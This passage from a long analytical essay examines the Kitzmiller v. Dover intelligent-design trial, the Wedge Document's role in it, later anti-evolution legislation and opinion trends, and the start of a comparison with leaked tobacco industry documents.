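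In 2004 the board's vocabulary changed much as the publisher's had in 1987. Board members argued openly for creationism in June and voted on intelligent design in October. Baksa testified that, as far as he knew at the time, "intelligent design" was simply a replacement for the word "creationism". In August the district's solicitor had warned by email that the Thomas More Law Center used "intelligent design" for "the creationism issue", and that recent talk of returning religion to the schools would make a lawsuit harder to win. The curriculum committee received the email and went ahead.

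The board said it wanted to improve science education and encourage critical thinking. But it consulted no scientists, overrode its science teachers and held no discussion of intelligent design before the vote. Several members who voted for the change admitted they did not understand intelligent design. One of them, Jane Cleaver, called it "intelligence design" throughout her testimony, and another, Heather Geesey, said she had deferred to Bonsell and Buckingham.

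Bonsell and Buckingham also hid how the district had obtained its sixty copies of *Pandas*. Buckingham had asked for money at his church before a Sunday service and raised $850. He wrote a cheque to Bonsell's father, with the book's title on it, and Bonsell's father bought the copies. The district then announced what appeared to be an anonymous donation, and when a former board member asked at a public meeting who had given the books, nobody told him.

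On 3 January 2005 the parents' lawyers questioned Bonsell and Buckingham under oath to decide whether to seek an emergency order against the policy. Neither man disclosed the collection or Buckingham's part in the donation, although the lawyers asked repeatedly. The full story came out only at trial, where Jones himself questioned Bonsell. Jones found that both men had lied, and that the lies had probably contributed to the lawyers' decision not to seek the order. Administrators read the statement to pupils later that January.

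Jones treated the false testimony as "sufficient and compelling evidence" that the board's secular reasons were insincere too. The false testimony alone would be weak evidence of this, since people also lie out of embarrassment or fear of losing a lawsuit. The inference is much stronger because Bonsell and Buckingham had openly stated a religious goal before anyone sued, then adopted secular language and denied under oath what witnesses and reporters had heard them say.

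Local people could see that the policy was religious without the Wedge Document. The parents' lawyers collected 225 letters to the editor and 62 editorials from the two York newspapers, and 146 of the letters and 45 of the editorials discussed the policy in religious terms. Judge Jones used them as evidence of how the community had understood the policy, not of what the board wanted.

### How a memo that no board member had read could count

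Forrest presented the Wedge Document to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania on 5 October 2005, after the defence had questioned her qualifications. She agreed that she was neither a scientist nor an expert on religion. She had spent three and a half years researching the movement for her book but had not interviewed any of its members, because she wanted to see how they explained themselves to their intended audiences. Interviews might have corrected some of her interpretations, but they could not have established what the movement's leaders had already said to their supporters.

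Thompson began his cross-examination of Forrest with the memo. The current board members who had voted for the policy had sworn that they had not seen or heard of the memo before the lawsuit. Thompson asked Forrest whether she had "one shred of evidence" to the contrary, and she said no. The Talk.Origins Archive, a website that defends evolution, reproduces the cross-examination.

Thompson then questioned Forrest about bias. She had belonged to the ACLU since 1979 and had served on the board of its Louisiana branch. She was also on an advisory council of Americans United, another of the organizations representing the parents, and belonged to a secular humanist association in New Orleans. She told him that she did not believe in the supernatural and that she had disagreed with the Center's aims before she began her book. Jones allowed most of these questions but stopped one about the ACLU's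 position on obscene material. Her commitments were a good reason to check how she had selected her quotations but gave little reason to doubt the documents, since Meyer had admitted years earlier that the memo was genuine.

The board's lawyers argued that the court should ignore the memo, the drafts of *Pandas* and Johnson's writings because the members had known nothing about them. Jones answered that these materials were evidence of what intelligent design is, which does not depend on what the board knew. The judge in *McLean* had used the writings of creation-science organizations in the same way, without asking whether Arkansas officials had read them.

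The endorsement test gave Jones another way to use the memo, because the test's reasonable observer is presumed to know the history behind a policy. He attributed this knowledge even to a hypothetical ninth-grader, who would interpret it with the sophistication of a child that age. Real ninth-graders in Dover had probably not studied the memo, a Seattle think tank's fundraising proposal. The test concerns what the state may appear to endorse, and it is a poor guide to how ordinary people form opinions of an advocacy group.

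Jones called the memo "dramatic evidence of ID's religious nature and aspirations" and read it as a statement of the whole movement's goals. He quoted its two governing goals and noted its programme of Christian apologetics. He wrote twice that the movement aimed to replace current science with "theistic and Christian science", citing page 6 of the trial exhibit.

Those words are not in the memo. The phrase on page 6 is "a science consonant with Christian and theistic convictions", which Jones quoted correctly in a footnote to the second passage, citing the same page of the same exhibit. Science consonant with Christian belief could be ordinary research whose results fit that belief, whereas "Christian science" suggests that the faith is part of the science. The mistake was probably careless. Elsewhere in the opinion, Jones wrote that religious "proponents of evolution" had championed equal-time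 laws when he obviously meant opponents.

The misquotation makes the memo sound worse, but it did not change the result. Jones accurately quoted the memo's governing goal of replacing materialistic explanations with a "theistic understanding" of nature. He could have made the same point by citing Johnson, who wrote that God is "objectively real as Creator" and that the biological evidence records this.

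Jones did not cite the memo in his long account of the board's purpose. The closest he came was a remark that the Discovery Institute and the Thomas More Law Center had "demonstrably religious, cultural, and legal missions". Under the Lemon test, an improper purpose was enough to strike down a policy, so the board would almost certainly have lost even if the memo had never become public.

### Why Jones ruled that intelligent design is not science

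Jones treated the scientific status of intelligent design as a separate question from its religious history. He wrote that its arguments "may be true" and took no position on whether they were. But he gave three reasons why it was not science, any one of which he held to be sufficient.

One reason was that intelligent design allows supernatural causes. Scientists look for natural explanations that others can test, a convention that philosophers call methodological naturalism. Behe had written that it was "implausible that the designer is a natural entity". Scott Minnich, another of the board's scientific experts, agreed that the rules of science would have to be broader to include intelligent design. Behe admitted on the witness stand that astrology would qualify as science under the wider definition he had proposed. Jones also cited the memo as evidence that the movement wanted to change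 the rules of science.

He also found that intelligent design rests on a false choice, because it treats evidence against evolution as evidence for design. The *McLean* judge had criticized creation science for the same "contrived dualism." If biologists cannot yet explain how a structure evolved, they may explain it later, and even if they never do, that would not show that somebody designed it.

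His remaining reason was that scientists had refuted the arguments against evolution. Behe had applied irreducible complexity to three systems:

- **The bacterial flagellum.** Kenneth Miller, the biologist who led the parents' scientific case, pointed to a simpler structure that some bacteria use to secrete proteins. It resembles part of the flagellum and works without the rest, so an ancestor of the motor could have been useful for another purpose.
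- **Blood clotting.** Behe had said that the chain of reactions needs all its parts. Whales and dolphins lack one of them and puffer fish lack three, and their blood still clots.
- **The immune system.** Behe had written in 1996 that science would never explain its origin. The parents' lawyers presented him with 58 peer-reviewed papers, nine books and several textbook chapters on how it evolved, and he did not accept that they answered his claim.

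The positive case for design was no stronger. Behe argued that we infer a designer when we see parts arranged for a purpose, and that the inference is stronger when the parts are more numerous and intricate. But he and Minnich conceded they had no measure of how much complexity would show design. The analogy with machines is also weak, because machines do not reproduce or undergo natural selection, and we know a good deal about the people who build them.

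Jones could consistently call intelligent design untestable and say that tests had refuted irreducible complexity because he separated two claims. Irreducible complexity is the claim that certain structures could not have evolved. Biologists can test it by looking for working intermediate forms, and they had found some. The claim that a designer made those structures would remain untested even if nobody had found any intermediates. This means that much of the laboratory evidence in the trial concerned evolution and not design.

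Jones added that intelligent design had produced no research or testing, that no peer-reviewed research, data or publications of any kind supported it, and that it had not won acceptance among scientists. Behe had made a narrower admission, that no peer-reviewed article supported by experiments or calculations gave a detailed, rigorous account of how any biological system had been designed. The Institute later claimed that at least seven articles supported intelligent design, which could be true without contradicting Behe.

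Jones's finding that intelligent design is not science therefore did not depend on anyone's hidden motives. He wrote that many of its leading advocates had "bona fide and deeply held beliefs" and that people should go on studying and debating it. Even a board with an entirely secular purpose would have lost before him, because he held that teaching a religious idea as science advances religion whatever the teachers intend.

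For that conclusion he needed to show that intelligent design was religious as well as unscientific. Astrology isn't science either, but a lesson on it would not necessarily promote a religion. He relied on intelligent design's appeal to a supernatural designer, the drafts of *Pandas*, the writings of the movement's leaders and the memo. The memo was most useful to him here, though the defence's experts had already conceded much of the point.

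### The Institute's objections

The Discovery Institute complained that the ruling harmed it over a policy it had opposed. On the day the parents sued, it publicly called the Dover policy misguided and asked the board to withdraw it. Jones did not mention that statement in his opinion.

He did record the Institute's earlier contacts with the board. Seth Cooper, one of its attorneys, had contacted Buckingham before June 2004, and in two more calls they discussed whether schools could lawfully teach intelligent design. The Institute sent Buckingham a book, a DVD and a video, and two of its lawyers later briefed the board in private. The board claimed legal privilege over the advice in the phone calls, so the court did not learn whether Cooper had warned Buckingham against going ahead. The Institute's public position makes it plausible that he did.

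Jones should have mentioned the Institute's opposition, if only for accuracy. But in his conclusion he blamed the board and a "public interest law firm eager to find a constitutional test case" (the Thomas More Law Center). The Institute's opposition could not have changed the legal result, because the case was about what the board had done and what the policy taught.

Judge Jones was harsher on the Discovery Institute's actual recommendation, which was to teach the controversy over evolution without teaching intelligent design. He called this "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard", and said that the movement's real aim was to replace evolutionary theory. The Wedge Document supports him on the long-term aim. But the Institute had reason to feel that he was judging a policy no school had brought before him, since the Dover board had gone well beyond it by naming intelligent design and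 recommending a textbook.

The Institute also argued that Jones need not have decided whether intelligent design is science. He had already found that the policy endorsed religion, and he later found that the board's secular purpose was a sham. Those findings would have been enough to decide the case. Jones said that the question was essential to his holding, and he hoped that answering it would spare other courts the expense of another trial.

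Only the first is a strong legal reason. The board had told every household in Dover that intelligent design was a scientific theory, and its expert witnesses said the same at trial. If they had been right, the board could have argued that it was just teaching more science, so a court could hardly assess its defence without asking whether the claim was true. His hope of sparing other courts was a practical reason, since a federal trial judge cannot bind judges in other districts. A narrower ruling would have been easier to defend as judicial restraint, but it would have left the board's main public claim unanswered.

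The Institute's most damaging complaint was that Jones had copied most of his section on whether intelligent design is science from the parents' lawyers. In December 2006 it published a comparison of the opinion with the findings the lawyers had proposed to him. By its count, more than 90 per cent of the section's roughly 6,000 words came from their text, verbatim or nearly so. The Institute said that he had copied their mistakes as well. Its main example was his statement that Behe had dismissed the papers on the immune system as not "good enough". Behe had in fact said that they were probably excellent but addressed a different question from his own.

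Judges routinely ask both sides to propose findings. Jones listed these proposals among the materials he had considered, and he said repeatedly in the opinion that he agreed with the plaintiffs. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticized judges for copying one side's text wholesale, but it held that such findings are still the court's own and stand unless clearly wrong. The practice was lawful. The Institute's complaint is mainly a reason not to treat that part of the opinion as an independent scholarly assessment.

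The correction about Behe is fair but barely affects the argument. He had written that science would never explain how the immune system evolved, and when he saw a large body of work on the subject, he said it did not address his question. The Institute would have needed to show that the evidence at trial favoured its side, and Behe's admissions about testing and publication make that very difficult.

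## What changed after the leak and after the ruling

Anyone could read the Institute's religious goals online from February 1999, almost seven years before a court first ruled on intelligent design in December 2005. Those years are the nearest thing to a test of what publication did by itself. During them the movement won over politicians and school officials, and its worst losses came only after the trial. This suggests that publishing a group's larger goal is not enough to discredit its moderate framing.

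### Gains while the memo was public

In June 2001 the US Senate voted 91–8 for a resolution by Rick Santorum, a Pennsylvania Republican, which said that pupils who study evolution should learn why it "generates so much continuing controversy". Phillip Johnson had helped write it. It mentioned neither design nor God, and most senators, who were working through a huge education bill, probably took it for a harmless line about critical thinking. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final No Child Left Behind Act but put a softer version in the accompanying report, which has no legal force. The Institute later advertised this as an endorsement by Congress.

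Ohio mattered more, because its board of education sets standards for the whole state. In 2002 the board was rewriting its science standards, and some members wanted to include intelligent design. As a compromise, Stephen Meyer proposed leaving intelligent design out and teaching scientific criticisms of Darwin's theory. The board roughly followed his suggestion. Under its new standards, pupils were to describe how scientists "critically analyze" evolutionary theory, and the board added a note that it was not requiring intelligent design. In 2004 it approved a similar model lesson. Meanwhile, Cobb County, Georgia, had put stickers in its biology textbooks calling evolution "a theory, not a fact".

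Conservatives won a majority on the Kansas state board of education in the 2004 election. The following May they held hearings on evolution, where the movement's witnesses testified and mainstream scientists refused to appear. On 8 November 2005 the board voted 6–4 for standards that listed objections to evolution and no longer defined science as the search for natural explanations. The new definition came close to the Wedge Document's goal for science as a whole.

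President George W. Bush gave the movement its most prominent support on 1 August 2005, when he told Texas reporters that schools should teach both sides. This went further than the Institute's own position. John West, one of its senior fellows, praised Bush for defending free speech on evolution, not for backing intelligent design. The Dover board's vote to name intelligent design in October 2004 had likewise given the idea a success that the Institute did not want.

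These gains do not prove that the leak did no harm, since nobody knows what the movement would have won without it. The Institute also reduced its demands. The memo had aimed for ten states to include design theory in their curricula, but Meyer asked Ohio only for criticism of Darwin. Opponents who could quote the memo may have helped force that retreat. But the *Edwards* decision had already made it legally risky to require intelligent design, and a careful lawyer would have advised the same retreat even if the memo had stayed private.

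Few people outside the dispute had read the memo before 2005, when it reached a national readership. On 21 August, three weeks after Bush's remark, the New York Times ran a front-page article on the Institute that described the movement's successes as following a path laid out in the memo. Religion News Service published its own account the same year. By then reporters had reason to look into the Institute, because the president had spoken up for its cause and a trial was about to start. The early years therefore show what happens when an embarrassing document is available but obscure. By the time the memo was well known, a federal court was already examining the movement, so there was never a period in which publicity was the only pressure on the movement.

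### The election and the legal bill in Dover

On 8 November 2005, the same day as the Kansas vote, Dover's voters replaced all eight board members who were up for election with challengers who opposed the policy. The trial had ended four days earlier, and the judge had not yet ruled. Some of the margins were narrow. The challengers did not ask voters to reject intelligent design altogether and were willing to let pupils discuss it in an elective course outside science.

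The voters had read weeks of local reporting on the trial, including the church collection for *Pandas* and board members' denials of what witnesses had heard them say. They also knew that the district might have to pay for the lawsuit. The memo was a small part of this, and it is unclear without a survey of the voters which part mattered most. The board's lawyers had argued during the six-week trial that the policy was not religious, but two days after the election the television evangelist Pat Robertson told his viewers that Dover had rejected God.

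The new board dropped the policy and did not appeal. Under federal civil rights law, a public body that loses a constitutional case usually has to pay the winning side's lawyers. The Thomas More Law Center had defended the old board for free, but the district was still liable for the parents' legal fees. The parents' lawyers put their costs at more than $2 million and settled in February 2006 for $1,000,011, or about $270 for each pupil in the district. Jones had already written of the "utter waste of monetary and personal resources". *Evolution and Creationism in America's Classrooms*, an article on biology teachers published three years after the trial, quotes the phrase.

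Dover's school politics did not settle down for good. NCSE's *Kitzmiller Trial* page lists a July 2026 article about local school board elections, whose headline describes the people involved as "still fighting".

### School boards outside Dover

Because nobody appealed, the ruling bound only one small district, but other school officials treated it as a warning. In January 2006 a school district in Lebec, California, offered an elective called "Philosophy of Design". Parents sued, and within weeks the district agreed to cancel the course and never offer it again.

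On 14 February 2006 the Ohio board voted 11–4 to delete the model lesson and the standard behind it. Members in favor argued that Dover had left the state open to a lawsuit. This was a larger loss for the Institute than Dover, because Ohio had followed its advice and had not required intelligent design, but still gave up the policy.

Kansas is weaker evidence of the ruling's influence. The state board kept its new standards after Jones ruled. Conservatives then lost their majority in the 2006 elections, and the new board dropped the standards on 13 February 2007, according to *Protecting evolution*, a guide for teachers facing such disputes. An earlier board had cut most of evolution from the standards in 1999, and its successor restored it in 2001. Dover may have helped the challengers in 2006, but Kansas voters had already shown that they could reverse a board's decision without it.

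In January 2005, months before the Dover trial began, a federal judge ordered Cobb County, Georgia, to remove its textbook stickers, which did not mention intelligent design. The county appealed, but the case ended in a settlement that favoured the challengers, according to *Teaching Evolution After Kennedy and Mahmoud*, a law review essay (Gouzoules, 2026). So the legal risk did not depend on the memo or on the words "intelligent design".

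The boards clearly changed their behaviour, but their members may not have changed their minds. An Ohio member who feared a seven-figure bill could vote to delete the lesson and still think it was a good one.

### How legislators changed the wording

State legislators faced less pressure, because they do not personally pay the legal fees and a proposed law cannot be challenged in court until it passes. *Scientific Illiteracy and the Partisan Takeover of Biology* reports that they introduced 12 anti-evolution bills in nine states in the first six weeks of 2006, more than in any earlier year. Eugenie Scott, who then ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), attributed the surge to state science standards rather than to Dover. Many states had recently added evolution to their standards, and No Child Left Behind would require schools to teach what the standards contained by the end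 of 2007, so districts that had avoided evolution for years could no longer do so.

Nick Matzke, an evolutionary biologist, studied where the wording of such bills came from. He was not a neutral observer, since he had worked at NCSE during the Dover case and helped the parents' lawyers. He and his former colleagues had noticed that the bills looked like edited copies of one another, and he used a standard method from biology to reconstruct how the texts had been copied and changed.

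Matzke described his method in Scientific American's *Antievolution Legislation Shows Descent with Modification*. He lined up the texts, recorded every difference, and ran the result through programs that biologists use on DNA, which look for the family tree that best explains which texts share which changes. If two bills have the same unusual clause and older bills lack it, they probably copied it from a common source. The study appeared online in *Science* in December 2015 and in print the following month. He also released the data in *Bonus material on The Evolution of Antievolution Policies After Kitzmiller v. Dover* (Matzke 2015), so that others could check how he had coded the bills.

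Accounts of the study differ on its size. NCSE's *Matzke's Kitzmas tree!* gives 75 bills and policies, whereas IFLScience gives 71 proposals, of which Matzke analysed 65 after removing those that were too short. Both describe a tree with two main branches, descended from a group of Alabama bills from 2004 and 2005. The "academic freedom acts", which would protect teachers who criticize evolution, developed from these bills. Some later acts also covered global warming and human cloning, and these developed into a separate branch, the "science education acts".

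The second branch, the science education acts, did better, passing in Louisiana in 2008 and in Tennessee in 2012. According to Ars Technica's report on the study, reposted in Boing Boing's *The evolution of anti-evolution bills* (2015), legislators had introduced only one academic freedom act of the older kind since 2011, but five science education acts in 2015 alone. The report suggested that the bills' drafters had added climate change to attract other conservatives.

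Opponents of evolution had begun to find new language before Dover, which complicates the usual story that the ruling forced them to. The first Alabama bills predate the ruling, and Ohio had adopted "critically analyze" in 2002. Matzke told Mirsky (2015), in *Evolution Still on Trial 10 Years after Dover*, that policies of this kind, which portray evolution as controversial without mentioning intelligent design, had then begun to spread. Dover made naming intelligent design much riskier, and legislators copied the policies that did not name it.

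The tree shows who copied whom, but not why. Matzke had separate evidence of motive, and his institute, NIMBioS, reported that most of the bills could be tied to creationism through their text or their sponsors' statements. *Evolutionists kill academic freedom bills*, an article in WORLD, the evangelical magazine to which Johnson had explained his views in 1996, said that most or all of the bills it covered followed a model statute drafted by the Discovery Institute. Reporters could therefore easily trace these bills to the organization behind the Wedge Document, and Louisiana and Tennessee passed their versions anyway.

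NCSE's *Anti-Science Education Legislation* counts at least sixty academic freedom bills, using the term for both branches, and only two passed, in Louisiana and Tennessee. In 2017, NCSE told PBS for *A new wave of bills takes aim at science in the classroom* that there were more bills than usual and that they had advanced further than any others in its 14 years of data.

The two laws' effects on classrooms are hard to determine. They allow teachers to criticize evolution but do not require it, so nobody has to report anything. WORLD wrote that Louisiana had seen no unintended consequences, while Matzke argued that such laws stop administrators from intervening when a teacher misrepresents the science. Both could be right, since complaints are less likely to come to light when administrators cannot intervene.

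### Public opinion and biology teachers

Americans have become more willing to accept evolution since 1999, but the timing does not fit either the leak or the ruling.

Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* (2024) continues a series that began in 1982. Gallup asks a national sample of about a thousand adults to choose among three accounts of human origins: God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so, humans developed over millions of years from less advanced forms of life with God's guidance, or they developed that way without it. The share choosing recent creation was 47% in 1999, a figure the blogger Rosa Rubicondior (2024) repeats in *Creationism in Crisis*. It was still 46% in May 2006, five months after the ruling, but had fallen to 37% by May 2024, the lowest in the series.

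Jon Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Public Acceptance of Evolution in the United States, 1985–2020*, used a different question, asking adults whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. The public was almost evenly divided for more than two decades, a period that included the leak, the trial and the ruling. Acceptance rose only in the following decade, reaching 54% by 2019.

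Biology teachers are a more relevant group, since Dover was about what they had to say in class. Penn State researchers surveyed a national sample of public high school biology teachers in 2007, and Berkman and Plutzer reported the results for 926 of them. Plutzer repeated the survey with NCSE in 2019, with a sample of 752, according to NCSE. The share who presented evolution as the scientific consensus rose from 51% to 67%, according to Education Next's *The Costs of Canceling Darwin*.

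| Survey | Sample | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, recent creation of humans | About 1,000 adults | 47% in 1999 | 37% in 2024 |
| Gallup, evolution without God | About 1,000 adults | 9% in 1999 | 24% in 2024 |
| Miller and colleagues, humans developed from earlier animals | National samples of adults | About even until around 2010 | 54% in 2019 |
| Teacher surveys, evolution presented as the consensus | 926 teachers, then 752 | 51% in 2007 | 67% in 2019 |

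*Teaching evolution in U.S. public schools* (Plutzer, Branch and Reid, 2020) also gives two less encouraging figures for 2007, more than a year after Jones ruled. Only about one teacher in three taught evolution as the leading scientific bodies recommend, a stricter standard than the one behind the 51%. About 13% emphasized to pupils that creationism was a valid scientific alternative.

None of these surveys can isolate the effect of exposing the Institute's goals. The pollsters did not ask people whether they had heard of the memo or the trial, so we can't compare those who had with those who hadn't. News of Dover reached every state at the same time, so no unaffected state can serve as a comparison. Both teacher surveys took place after the ruling, and there is no equivalent survey from before it.

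Some other explanations have better support. Miller and his colleagues fitted a statistical model to their surveys and attributed the rise to more people going to college and taking science courses there, greater scientific literacy and declining religious fundamentalism. Plutzer and his colleagues attributed the improvement among teachers partly to younger teachers entering the profession and partly to changes among those already teaching before Dover. The ruling may have influenced the second group, but they had also received new state standards and textbooks in the meantime.

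The best causal evidence concerns school standards and comes from *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022). States changed their coverage of evolution in different years, so Arold could compare pupils in the same state who went through school just before and just after a change, using pupils in other states to account for national trends. Pupils who had studied under fuller standards knew more about evolution and were more likely to believe in it as adults, but were no less religious. Arold writes elsewhere that 22 states expanded their coverage between 2000 and 2009. That period began the year after the leak and included the ruling, so fuller standards could have caused part of the later change in opinion even without either event.

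Court rulings may still have indirectly affected what pupils learned by influencing the people who write standards and protecting those standards from dilution, as in Ohio. This process is slower than a scandal that turns the public against a movement, but there is better evidence for it.

### The Supreme Court drops the test used in Dover

The legal basis for the Dover ruling has since weakened. Jones relied on the Lemon and endorsement tests. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court sided with a high school football coach who prayed on the field after games. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that courts should no longer use the Lemon test and its offshoots, and should instead interpret the ban on establishing religion by "reference to historical practices and understandings".

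That standard is of little help in a dispute over biology lessons, because public schools hardly existed when Americans adopted the First Amendment. Gouzoules, who teaches law at the University of Missouri, thinks that laws requiring creationism would still fail. *Epperson*, the 1968 case on the Arkansas ban, came before the Lemon test and does not depend on it. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Epperson*, so lower courts must follow it. He also argues that even judges who want a weaker separation of church and state generally agree that the government may not prefer one religious view to another, and that creationist laws do this, since many churches accept evolution.

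This leaves some room for evidence about motive, because the Court in *Epperson* also looked at why Arkansas had passed its law. But no clear rule would require a judge hearing a case like Dover today to consider the memo as a reasonable observer would.

The Lemon test had also discouraged bills, because state attorneys general used to advise legislators that measures against evolution would fail it. Gouzoules sees renewed interest in such measures since the test was abandoned. Oklahoma legislators considered but did not pass a bill in 2024 that would have required any teacher who taught evolution to teach creationism or intelligent design as well. That year West Virginia passed a law that bars officials from stopping teachers who answer pupils' questions about "scientific theories of how the universe and/or life came to exist".

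The West Virginia bill originally stated that teachers could teach intelligent design. Legislators removed the mention of intelligent design, much as the publisher of *Pandas* had removed "creation" in 1987. This time the public could compare the versions, but the bill still passed. The final text does not specify whether intelligent design counts as a scientific theory, so a court may have to decide the question that Jones had hoped to settle.

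In *Merry 20th Kitzmas!*, Matzke (2025) wrote that he had collected and coded the anti-evolution bills proposed since 2015 but had not yet built the new tree. His collection, posted on The Panda's Thumb, includes an Oklahoma bill called the "Scientific Education and Academic Freedom Act", whose title combines the names of the two branches he had found.

The Supreme Court opened another route in June 2025 with *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted to withdraw their children, on religious grounds, from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The Court sided with the parents, holding that requiring young children to attend such lessons could burden their parents' religious freedom. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that lessons on evolution could be next.

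Gouzoules doubts that parents could win a similar case over evolution, since pupils mostly study it in high school and a biology teacher cannot easily separate it from the rest of the course. He is more worried that schools will avoid the subject to save trouble. Publishers did this after the Scopes trial, and one of the most widely used biology textbooks did not mention Darwin until the early 1960s. Gouzoules's argument is a forecast made less than a year after *Mahmoud*, but the publishers' response to Scopes is a good precedent for it.

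*Mahmoud* also reverses the incentive to disguise religious objections to evolution. Gouzoules notes that people who challenge lessons on sexuality stress their religious beliefs because religious claims do better in court, while opponents of evolution have repeatedly presented religious objections as secular ones. Opponents of evolution had an incentive to do this under the old rules, but a parent who wants to take a child out of a biology class now has good reason to state the religious objection openly. Part of what the critics called deception was therefore a response to the legal rules, and it may become less common as those rules change.

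### The Institute twenty years later

The Discovery Institute survived the ruling, and some of the same people still work on its campaigns. Casey Luskin, who was the contact for its model academic freedom statute in 2008, appeared on its podcast for the ruling's twentieth anniversary. In ID the Future's *Casey Luskin* (2025), the Institute says intelligent design has "flourished as a scientific research program" since Dover. The claim is publicity and isn't evidence that biologists take the idea more seriously. But the Institute has kept an audience large enough to support a podcast, books and a staff.

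The ruling has not changed the minds of the movement's leaders either. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Twenty Years On*, Dembski (2026) does not treat it as a refutation of intelligent design. Dembski, who had been academic editor for the publisher of *Pandas*, says he was an expert witness for the board until the Thomas More Law Center refused to let him have his own lawyer at his deposition and dropped him. He blames the law centre for that episode.

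Stephen Meyer has become more open about God. His 2021 book *Return of the God Hypothesis* argues from physics and biology to a personal creator. In the years around Dover, the Institute's official answer was that science could not identify the designer, so this is a large change of emphasis for the Center's director. He kept his position, and the change probably didn't surprise his readers, who had heard the same from Johnson for years. The memo could not damage the Institute much among people who already shared its goals. Its donors in the late 1990s had given to Christian causes, and it would have been odd for them to leave because the Institute turned out to be pursuing one.

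One federal judge relied partly on the memo in finding that intelligent design is religious, and school boards then acted on his ruling, mostly to avoid paying for another lawsuit. Newspaper editors also changed how they described the movement. By August 2005 the country's most influential newspaper was using the memo to explain the Institute to its readers, which national reporters had little reason to do before a trial was approaching. The effect on editors is harder to measure than a vote or a judgment, but it is the change most directly due to the memo, which gave them a short text to quote.

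Legislators had less to lose because many of them represented voters who agreed with the religious aim, so proof of that aim did not embarrass them. In West Virginia, they could name intelligent design in a draft, delete it and still pass the bill. In recent years, legislators have turned much of their attention to other subjects. Education Week (2023) reported that lawmakers in 44 states had proposed limits on how teachers discuss racism and sexism since January 2021, and that the movement behind these proposals had mostly targeted history and novels rather than science. If that shift has reduced the pressure on biology teachers, the reduction is not due to the memo or Judge Jones's ruling.

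## Other exposed documents from tobacco firms, climate scientists and the Heartland Institute

The Discovery Institute kept its staff and audience after the leak and the Dover ruling, but one case cannot show how exposure usually turns out. Three other groups have had to answer for internal papers that became public: American cigarette companies, climate scientists at a British university, and the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. Their cases can be compared with Dover by what the papers showed, whether they contradicted the group's public statements, who judged them and what changed.

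### The cigarette companies

By the end of 1953, evidence that smoking caused lung cancer had reached the popular press. The presidents of the leading American cigarette companies met to plan a response and jointly hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 they ran a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which treated the link with cancer as unproven and called for more research. According to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, the industry kept to this "open question" position for more than forty years.

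The tobacco industry's most quoted document dates from 1969, when somebody at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed running advertisements that answered the industry's critics. "Doubt is our product", the writer said, reasoning that doubt was the best way to compete with what the public had heard about smoking and disease. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, a page on a website that tracks corporate lobbying, gives only an educated guess at who wrote the document.

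Like the Wedge Document, the memo is short, quotable and about strategy. It proves less by itself than its fame suggests. The author added that a public controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health", so he may have believed the industry's case. A fraud claim needed evidence that executives knew their statements were false.

That evidence began to come out in the 1990s. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, took a large set of internal papers, and the company sued him. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* recounts how two lawyers passed the papers to Congress and how someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent them to Stanton Glantz, an anti-smoking professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They ended up on the internet. In a July 1963 memo, the company's general counsel assessed the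 damage that a coming Surgeon General's report might do. The memo indicates that senior executives already knew smoking was dangerous. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* introduced a series of articles on the papers with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*.

Lawsuits then exposed far more documents than Williams had taken. In 1998 the main companies settled with 46 states and agreed to post online the papers they had produced in litigation. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of the industry's documents.

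In 1999 the federal government sued the companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organized crime that also covers repeated fraud by mail or broadcast. The trial lasted nine months and had almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in an opinion of 1,683 pages, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *The RICO case turns 10 today* (2016). She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that secondhand smoke is harmful, that nicotine is addictive, that they adjusted nicotine to keep smokers addicted, and that they marketed to young people. They had also sold "light" cigarettes as healthier although they knew they were not, and suppressed research. The government failed to prove some of its allegations, including that the companies deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the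 market.

The internal papers mattered most on the question of intent. Some showed what a particular executive had been told. Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied in a 1971 television interview that cigarettes were a hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although the company's head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. More often, Kessler had to infer what a speaker knew. Company scientists would find that smoking was addictive, the company would acknowledge the finding in internal memos, and then a senior executive would deny it in public. The appeal judges held that a court may infer an intent to deceive from this pattern, even if the memos had not gone directly to the executive who spoke.

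The companies objected that Kessler had pooled the knowledge of many employees without finding that any one of them meant to deceive. The D.C. Circuit doubted that such pooling was proper, but upheld her ruling because she had also found that the senior officials who made the statements knew they were false. This standard was stricter than the one in Dover, where Judge Jones could count the Wedge Document against board members who had never heard of it.

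Some insiders understood the difference between raising doubts and lying. In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". But the industry's spokesmen did deny it, and one said on television that smokers were attached to cigarettes much as other people are to chocolate or the news. William Kloepfer, the institute's head of public relations, had warned its president that their basic position might lead to a finding that they were "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

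Kessler imposed no orders on one company, Liggett, which she found had withdrawn from the conspiracy. Liggett had publicly admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and had helped the state and federal governments against its competitors.

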